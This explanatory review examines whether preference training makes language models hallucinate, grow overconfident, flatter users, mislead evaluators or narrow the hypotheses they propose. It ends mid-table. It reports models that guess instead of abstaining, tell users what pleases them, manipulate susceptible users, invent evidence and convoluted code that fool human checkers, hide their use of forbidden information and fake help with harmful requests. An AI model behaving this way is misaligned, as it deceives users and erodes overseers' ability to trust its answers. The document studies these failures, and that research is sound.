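A length penalty would shorten reasoning too, since filler would lower the score and earn nothing. But the penalty can also remove useful checks and information that people want. Chua and Evans warn that under a strong penalty, a model may learn to do steps internally instead of writing them down. Its answers would stay just as good, but the trace would no longer show how it reached them.

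## Does preference training cause hallucination and overconfidence?

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false, or that is unsupported by a document the model should be relying on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

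Each date was a factual error. Giving a date at all was a failure to abstain, since the model could have said it didn't know. Claiming to be 95% sure would have been false confidence. These faults don't always go together. "Possibly 7 March, but I'm guessing" is a factual error without false confidence, and a model can learn more facts while guessing more often about the ones it doesn't know.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration does not measure knowledge. A model that guesses birthdays at random and gives each guess a 1-in-365 chance of being right is perfectly calibrated. Researchers measure a model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from its stated certainty, or from whether it still answers when a mistake carries a heavy penalty.

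### Hallucination starts before preference training

Base models hallucinate too, and they would even if their training text contained no errors. A model can learn spelling from its regularities, but no pattern connects a person to a birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a base model makes errors:

error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of statements sorted wrongly when the model's own probabilities are used to separate an even mix of valid and wrong statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong statements, and δ measures one form of miscalibration. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the model sorts dates no better than chance, the misclassification rate is 0.5, and nearly every date it gives will be wrong unless δ is large. The theory also predicts that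 if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text badly, so its miscalibration δ is large. Removing hallucinations therefore requires giving up some of the base model's calibration, and a loss of calibration after training isn't always a bad sign.

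### When does guessing pay?

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues suggest charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

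which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.2 points, while one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |
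| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues' argument is mainly about benchmarks. Of the ten popular ones they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the same work, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but do encourage guessing. Developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by their benchmark scores, and guessing raises those scores.

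*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so o4-mini looks like the better model on accuracy alone.

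The argument applies directly to training with verifiable rewards, where "I don't know" usually gets the same reward of 0 as a wrong answer. If GRPO samples eight answers to a question, and one is a lucky guess, five are wrong and two are "I don't know", the mean reward is 0.125. The lucky guess then gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven answers get −0.38 each, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

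A preference reward has no fixed price for "I don't know", because the raters' choices set it. If a reward model gives average scores of r_right, r_wrong and r_idk to the three kinds of answer, guessing pays when

p > (r_idk − r_wrong) / (r_right − r_wrong)

Suppose a right answer scores 2, "I don't know" scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. The model should then answer only when it is more than 50% sure. But raters miss some errors, and a wrong answer they mistake for a right one also scores 2. If they catch 80% of wrong answers, a wrong answer scores 0.4 on average and the threshold falls to 37.5%. If they catch only half, the threshold falls to zero, and a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

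So preference training could discourage hallucination on subjects that raters know well and encourage it on subjects they can't check. An assured tone could encourage it further by making errors harder to spot. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit their rewards, lists an authoritative tone among the surface features that preference rewards can favour.

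### Calibration before and after training

The best-known evidence that RLHF harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, whose charts Kalai and colleagues reprint. OpenAI compared the probability the model gave each option in multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training with RLHF.

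Human taste need not have caused this overconfidence. Any reward that favours the likelier answer sharpens a model's probabilities, even if the rater is perfectly fair. For example, there may be a large group of questions that a model can't tell apart, where A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time. A calibrated base model gives A a probability of 60%. If it is then trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. At the optimum, the odds on A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 · e², or about 11, so the model gives A a probability of 92% although A is still right only 60% of the time.

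A model's stated confidence is a better test of whether human preferences are to blame. In 2024 Jixuan Leng and colleagues found that reward models used for RLHF tended to give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of how good the answers were. They also found that RLHF made models more overconfident in what they said. They reduced the problem by training the reward model on examples with stated confidence, so that high confidence raised the score only when the answer was good. This is fairly direct evidence for the harm that critics describe. However, the experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters and asked for explicit confidence scores, which most users never see.

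In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four more recent models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question, including the credit for abstaining. All four models abstained more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. At settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. At a penalty of 3, the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but a negative score means that less than 75% of the answers given were right.

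That is strong evidence of overconfidence on these questions, but SimpleQA may exaggerate it. SimpleQA selected questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and questions chosen for being deceptive can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. The test also used finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

### Do trained models make more things up?

In OpenAI's early tests, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, compared with 41% for the base model, GPT-3. A version trained only with supervised fine-tuning made things up less often than the final model. The improvement therefore seems to come from the example answers used in fine-tuning, and the preference training that followed (RLHF) reversed some of it.

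Kalai and colleagues cite more favourable results, in which RLHF and DPO reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The threshold argument would predict this improvement, because many raters can recognise such claims as false, whereas an obscure date is harder to check.

The evidence on reasoning models is harder to interpret. DeepSeek reported better SimpleQA results for R1, while OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than the older o1. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared a range of reasoning models with related models that don't reason at length. Their figures include these, in per cent correct:

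| Comparison | Training for reasoning | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning, then RL | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | Fine-tuning, then RL | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
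| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 distilled version | Fine-tuning only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1 distilled version | Fine-tuning only | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models that were fine-tuned on long reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning improved on both tests. Most of the others lost accuracy on at least one. Yao and colleagues also report that models given only one of these two stages were badly calibrated, and that their activations had lost some information about whether an answer was likely to be right. Those models were more likely to repeat the same flawed idea in different words. Those trained only with reinforcement learning also tended to give answers that didn't match their reasoning.

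The table doesn't measure how often models invent answers very well, because a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both count as failures. R1 and V3 also differ in more than their training for reasoning. The Qwen3-32B row compares one model in two modes, so it shows the effect of thinking at length, not of training for reasoning. The reinforcement learning that Yao and colleagues studied rewards verifiable answers, but R1's training also used preference rewards, so the study doesn't show whether the preference rewards helped or hurt.

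Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute hallucination in these models partly to rewards that check only the final answer, which they say let shallow or excessive reasoning through and produce persuasive but false traces. They measured how much a model's predictions change across its later layers at each reasoning step, and found that this measure fluctuated more in the early steps of hallucinated traces. But they ran this analysis on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, without any reinforcement learning of its own. The pattern may come from R1 or from imitating R1 badly.

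### Questions with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition maths with PPO and a verifiable reward, then tested whether they would abstain on unanswerable questions. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems called UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three models also abstained less after training.

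In one example, Shi and colleagues took a problem in which someone erases one number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the remaining numbers have an average of 35 7/17. They removed the words "starting with 1", which leaves too little information to find the erased number. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

This is what we would expect from an incentive to guess. Every problem in the ordinary training set had an answer, so "I don't know" was never rewarded. Shi and colleagues suggest that preference data may contain too few rewarded refusals, but their experiment used no preference data. It shows that rewarding correctness can make a model answer when it should abstain, even without human ratings.

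### Finding facts the model already has

Reinforcement learning can also help a model recall facts. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, using medical codes among other things. An ordinary chat model asked what code 57.95 stands for may try to recall the answer in one step, whereas a reasoning model works down from the chapter to the group of codes and then to the procedure, which is replacing a urinary catheter.

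On the full set of medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 was right 54.1% of the time when asked for a direct answer, and R1 77.8%. When prompted to work through the hierarchy, V3 scored 71.7% and R1 79.2%. So V3 seems to have had much of the missing knowledge but failed to retrieve it when answering directly. R1's method doesn't always help, though. When the models had to trace two patent codes to their nearest shared category, V3 recalled the path better for the closest pairs, and R1 did better when the path was longer.

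These were finished models with different training, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on obscure facts that it had probably never seen, then tested it on common facts that it had failed to recall in three attempts. The training and test sets covered different kinds of relation, so the model could not simply have learned the answers:

| Training method | Test facts recalled |
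|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the correct answers | 0.96% |
| Fine-tuning once on the model's own correct attempts | 2.40% |
| Repeating that with fresh attempts | 9.62% |
| GRPO with fresh attempts | 10.1% |

The score before training was 0% by construction, and the model might have recalled a few of the recovered facts on a fourth try even without training. The much lower scores in the first two rows suggest that luck explains only a small part of the gain. Fresh attempts made the biggest difference, while GRPO's comparison of good and bad attempts added almost nothing. On a larger Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, reinforcement learning recovered 7.05% of the facts and ordinary fine-tuning recovered 0.64%.

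Differences in training may explain why this result seems to conflict with the sharp drops on TriviaQA. Zhang and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model and trained it on factual questions, while DeepMath-Zero and DAPO-Qwen-32B were trained from base models on maths problems. Reinforcement learning may improve recall when it rewards recall, but may not preserve it otherwise. None of these rewards came from human preferences, and better recall doesn't make a model respond with "I don't know" when it lacks a fact.

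### Rewarding doubt

Shi and colleagues' remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and give a point for "I don't know" on those. These are the results after training with and without them, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without | With | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP (unanswerable maths), refused | 8 | 85 | 0 | 79 |
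| SelfAware (unanswerable factual questions), refused | 9 | 99 | 1 | 70 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths), correct | 90 | 85 | 83 | 79 |
| MATH-500, correct | 72 | 72 | 43 | 40 |
| AMC23 (competition maths), correct | 57 | 50 | 15 | 12 |

The refusals carried over from maths to factual questions, which suggests that the model learned something fairly general. Shi and colleagues say that it learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge, but that may be too generous, because they don't report how often it refused factual questions that do have answers. A model that refused too readily would also do well on SelfAware, and excessive refusal may partly explain the lower maths scores. Another model wrote the unanswerable problems, and a manual check found that about 13% of its edits had failed, so some of the training probably rewarded refusing answerable questions.

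Their reward also gives no credit for "I don't know" on a problem that has an answer, however hard the problem is. The model gains by abstaining only when the question is more likely to be faulty than the model's answer is to be right. This mostly teaches the model to spot faulty questions, which is useful but different from admitting ignorance.

Mehul Damani and colleagues reward accurate confidence instead, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method, RLCR, asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1:

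reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by reporting a confidence of q = p, and finding a better answer still increases its reward because p² rises with p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.20. Damani and colleagues found that rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it without lowering accuracy. RLCR doesn't teach the model to abstain, since even a poor guess has a positive expected reward, but an application could use the stated confidence to decide when to withhold an answer.

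Remedies like these may look bad on the usual benchmarks. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer a question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a reason to reject the method. But when the question stated the penalty for a mistake, the method beat the ordinary model at every penalty. When the penalty was zero, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

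Preference training can reduce hallucination if the preferred answers are the more factual ones. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues ranked pairs of answers by how factual they were, using either reference texts or the model's own confidence, and trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them with DPO. When the model wrote biographies, the share of its claims that were false was less than half that of Meta's chat version, which was trained with RLHF. Since DPO is an ordinary preference method, this suggests that the choice of labels matters more than the use of comparisons. Such labels are much harder to get when no reference text covers the question, and a model's own confidence is a poor substitute if the model is confident in wrong answers.

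## Does preference training teach models to please or mislead people?

Most preference labels record which answer somebody liked. When that person is mistaken, the mistake becomes part of the training target.

This does more harm when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose raters compare a right answer with a wrong one, pick the right one 70% of the time and err at random otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the right answer scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. The random errors shrink the gap, but training still pushes towards the right answer. If 60% of raters share a misconception, though, the wrong answer scores about 0.41 points higher and the policy learns to give it. More comparisons from the same raters wouldn't help, because the reward model would only estimate their mistaken preference more precisely.

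One mistake raters may share is preferring answers that agree with them. A model is sycophantic if it makes its answers less accurate to suit a user's views or feelings.

### Annotators and users

Paid annotators follow written instructions and often rate answers to somebody else's question. Developers can check their ratings and drop careless annotators. A user who presses the thumbs-up button may be rating an assessment of their own essay or business plan. Nobody has told the user to put accuracy first, and they may press the button simply because the answer pleased them.

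User ratings also let a model learn which users it can manipulate. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded it, even when only 2% of users did, and behaved well with the rest. Ratings from annotators who read strangers' conversations reveal much less about who can be manipulated.

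### Where sycophancy comes from

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models for sycophancy by giving them a short biography of a user and then asking a question on which that user would have a view. On questions about philosophy and language research, their largest models gave the user's presumed answer more than 90% of the time. Models that had received no RLHF were about as sycophantic, so the study showed that RLHF didn't remove sycophancy. It didn't show that RLHF causes it, although people often cite it as proof.

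In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning, made Google's PaLM models more sycophantic on opinion questions. So a model can become sycophantic before preference training starts.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, abandoned correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", leaned towards answers the user hinted at, and repeated the user's errors. In Anthropic's comparison data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs.

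They also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that it rewards flattery, since a bare correction is also less useful. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model preferred the sycophantic answer less often, but still did so 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. People also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to debunk.

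Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of several answers, some kinds of sycophancy became less common. But the answers it picked were still more sycophantic than those it picked when prompted to favour truthful ones. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

### When does training amplify it?

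The optimum of the training objective shows why the effect can go either way. Take a user who states a false belief, and suppose for simplicity that all answers agreeing with it get one score and all answers correcting it get another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the agreeing answers' score minus the other answers' score. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, its odds are 0.25. The table gives the rate of agreement at the optimum for a few made-up rater preferences:

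| Comparisons won by the agreeing answer | Score gap | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 17% | 8% |
| 55% | +0.20 | 23% | 41% |
| 65% | +0.62 | 32% | 85% |

With a weak KL penalty, training turns raters' slight preference for or against sycophantic answers into a large change in the same direction in the model. That preference can differ between praising an essay and endorsing a false claim, so one training run can increase one kind of sycophancy while reducing another.

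Shapira, Benade and Procaccia at Harvard published a formal analysis of this amplification in 2026. They also derived a correction that subtracts a penalty for unwarranted agreement from the reward. To apply it, a developer must distinguish unwarranted from warranted agreement, which is hard when nobody has checked whether the user is right.

Recent tests still find plenty of sycophancy in finished models. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford, found it in 58% of cases across versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on mathematical and medical questions. That figure overstates the problem because it includes cases where the model changed a wrong answer to a right one under pressure. Only about 15% of cases went from right to wrong. On BrokenMath, a benchmark that gives models false theorems to prove, the best model tested went along with the false claim 29% of the time.

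Developers can reduce the problem. Wei and colleagues did so with a small set of synthetic examples in which the truth of a claim didn't depend on the user's opinion. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70–85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involved user ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users posted examples of the model's extravagant praise, including congratulations to someone who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

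In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some internal testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because its other tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, looked good.

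According to OpenAI, one reward had restrained sycophancy and another had encouraged it, so its account doesn't show that preference training in general causes sycophancy. The update also included other changes, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a version that lacked only the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much those ratings contributed.

Users may not always reward flattery, either. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model became surer that they were in the right. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. But a 2024 study by María Victoria Carro found that sycophancy reduced people's trust in an assistant. People may well like hearing that they were right in a quarrel but be annoyed when an assistant repeats a factual mistake they could have looked up.

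### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

A sycophantic model tells people what they already believe, but a model could also learn to persuade them of something new and false. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Few studies of preference training include tests on people.

Their question-answering task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on example arguments, then trained it with PPO in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on human judgements of arguments about these passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter their own prompts and vote between two models' answers.

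Their programming task used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. They had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. This is a weak verifiable reward rather than a preference reward. They chose it because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. It matched human verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

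For the final evaluation, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

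| Task and reward | Answers approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. Before the training, the evaluators were not much better than chance on the questions, where guessing between two possible answers gives an error rate of 50%. When they judged answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline, since they used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs after the training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

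After training, the model argued more coherently for wrong answers. The original model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained model kept to one answer and invented better evidence for it. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more convoluted logic, which made them harder to read. One program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test its evaluator wrote. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

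Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and approval of wrong answers grew much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, not reinforcement learning in general.

### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original paper's code and found problems the paper hadn't mentioned. They had meant to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

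The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as lacking enough information to settle the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the story. So the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, the reward model couldn't have recognised it, and training could teach the policy little except how to sound convincing.

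They then reran the Chatbot Arena version, giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, had the policy reason before answering, and revised the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (36% to 70% according to their appendix), whereas the original experiment had found no gain. The reward rose too, so in this run, training with a reward model fitted to people's preferences made the policy right more often.

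Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that again shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows how much the full story mattered. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so this run didn't meet their definition of reward hacking. In their summary, they attribute all of the original reward hacking to the missing information, which this run contradicts. The newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop the decline, but they didn't test those two changes separately.

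A larger gap in the re-examination is that it involved no human evaluators. A model can become right more often and also more convincing when it is wrong, but nobody has measured whether this happens. Suppose the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, as in the new run, while approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the old one. People would then accept a wrong answer 20% of the time instead of 24%. They would be slightly better off overall, but worse at spotting the errors that remained.

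Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain the models with the task-specific reward or on the programming task. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result.

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because they wanted to see what happens when supervision is poor. They said they hid the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long text, and that shortening inputs is common when computing power is limited. They maintain that the deception was unintended, saying they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception directly.

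That is a fair defence of the word "unintended", but not of the paper's description of its method as a standard RLHF pipeline. The evaluators in the human study could consult the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The human results still show that training against a grader that can't check the facts can make wrong answers more persuasive, though not how often ordinary preference training does this. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that it has already happened in products trained on users' ratings.

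### Explanations that leave out the cheating

A reward model that has the full text still has no access to how the language model reached its answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to look at the solutions. They also asked it to fill a gap in a sentence with "his" or "her" without relying on stereotypes about the person's job. The reward model gave correct maths answers high scores, but lower ones if the explanation admitted using the book.

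When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the share of stereotyped answers on the pronoun task rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while the share of explanations that mentioned the job rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The model's reliance on the job, measured by replacing it with a neutral word such as "person", grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points.

The maths result is weaker evidence of more cheating and less honesty than it appears, because much of the accuracy gain came from picking better answers. When the book held the right solution, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But accuracy rose even more when the book held an unrelated solution, so the benefit of having the right one shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0.

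Ferreira and colleagues also trained models with DPO on pairs ranked by two reward models. In seven of eight comparisons, training made the model rely more on the forbidden information without a matching increase in how often it admitted using it. They reduced the number of misleading explanations by running each problem again without that information and telling the reward model whether the answer had changed. This method works only when the developer already knows which information the model shouldn't use.

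### Indifference to the truth

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues studied a different fault in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Their index compares what a model claims with how likely its own probabilities make the claim:

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

A model scores 0 if it always says what it believes or always says the opposite, because in both cases its claims depend on its beliefs. It scores 1 if its claims are unrelated to its beliefs.

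"Machine Bullshit" tested shopping assistants before and after RLHF, with rewards based on how satisfied simulated customers were. Customer satisfaction rose substantially after training, and so did an index of how weakly the assistants' claims tracked their internal estimates of what was true. The assistants became much more likely to say that a product had a feature the customer wanted when they had no information about it. Their internal estimates hadn't become much less accurate, so the change was mainly in what they were willing to claim. The customers gave their ratings before they could find out whether the product suited them, so the assistants could earn higher rewards by making unfounded claims.

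*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports no clear effect of preference training on another kind of deception, in which some models pretend to help with a dangerous request but give instructions that don't work. The researchers gave models an explicit choice between faking an answer, refusing and complying. Models that had only had supervised fine-tuning faked an answer 3.0% of the time on average, and the same models after DPO did so 2.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

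The published table covers only five pairs of models. Faking rose from 0.6% to 8.0% in one, fell in two others (from 7.2% to zero in the larger case), and stayed at zero in the remaining two. With so few pairs and such varied results, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Deceiving someone who wants to cause harm is also different from persuading an ordinary user that a wrong answer is right, so the result doesn't contradict the findings about shopping assistants.

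### What agreement does to a user's own reasoning

A sycophantic assistant can mislead people without stating anything false. In a well-known puzzle, a person has to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many people guess "numbers that go up by two", when the rule is "any rising numbers". If the person asks for another example and the assistant offers 8, 10, 12, those numbers fit both rules, so the person still can't tell which one is right.

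Examples chosen to fit a person's guess can make the person more confident even when the guess is wrong. Suppose the true rule allows any three rising numbers, but the person guesses that the numbers must go up by two, which is true of one in 20 rising triples. If the person assumes that the assistant picks examples at random from those the true rule allows, each example that goes up by two will seem 20 times as likely under the guess as under the true rule. After two such examples, someone who began with even odds would be more than 99% sure of the wrong rule.

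Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tested this in 2026 with a modified version of the puzzle and more than 500 participants. People who worked with an ordinary language model found the rule about as rarely as people whose assistant was told to be sycophantic, and became about as overconfident. Those who received unbiased examples of the true rule found it five times as often. The experiment didn't compare models from before and after preference training, so the ordinary model's behavior could have come from any stage of training.

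Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed with a mathematical model that even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief while talking to a sycophantic assistant. Preventing the assistant from making things up didn't eliminate the effect, because it could still choose which true facts to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy in advance didn't eliminate it either.

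## Does preference training narrow the hypotheses a model proposes?

Generating hypotheses means proposing several distinct explanations or approaches before anyone knows which is right. For example, if someone asks a language model why their website has slowed down, it might suggest that the database is overloaded, a recent update contains a bug, or someone is flooding the site with traffic. Twenty answers that all give an overloaded database as the cause contain only one hypothesis, even if they are worded differently.

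Critics of preference training worry that the most popular explanation will crowd out the rest. The evidence depends partly on how researchers measure variety:

- Variety of wording is the share of short word sequences in a set of answers that don't repeat.
- Variety of meaning is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings.
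- Distinct solutions are answers that differ in substance, such as programs that compute different things.
- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Counting distinct solutions comes closest to counting the hypotheses a model proposes. Twenty rewordings of one idea can score high on measures of varied wording, and pass@k measures only whether at least one of k attempts is correct.

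### How a slight preference crowds out the alternatives

Suppose a model proposes hypotheses A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. That puts A's score ln 1.5, or about 0.405 points, above B's. As with sycophancy, training multiplies the odds by exp(gap/β), which can also be written in terms of the raters' choices:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

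where p is the share of raters who prefer A. At β = 1 the model proposes A 60% of the time, in line with the raters. At β = 0.1 the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model proposes A 98% of the time, although four raters in ten liked B better.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived this result for both RLHF and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They say developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the effect is usually strong.

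The same thing happens with longer lists. This made-up example has four hypotheses that are equally likely at first:

| Hypothesis | Score | Before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
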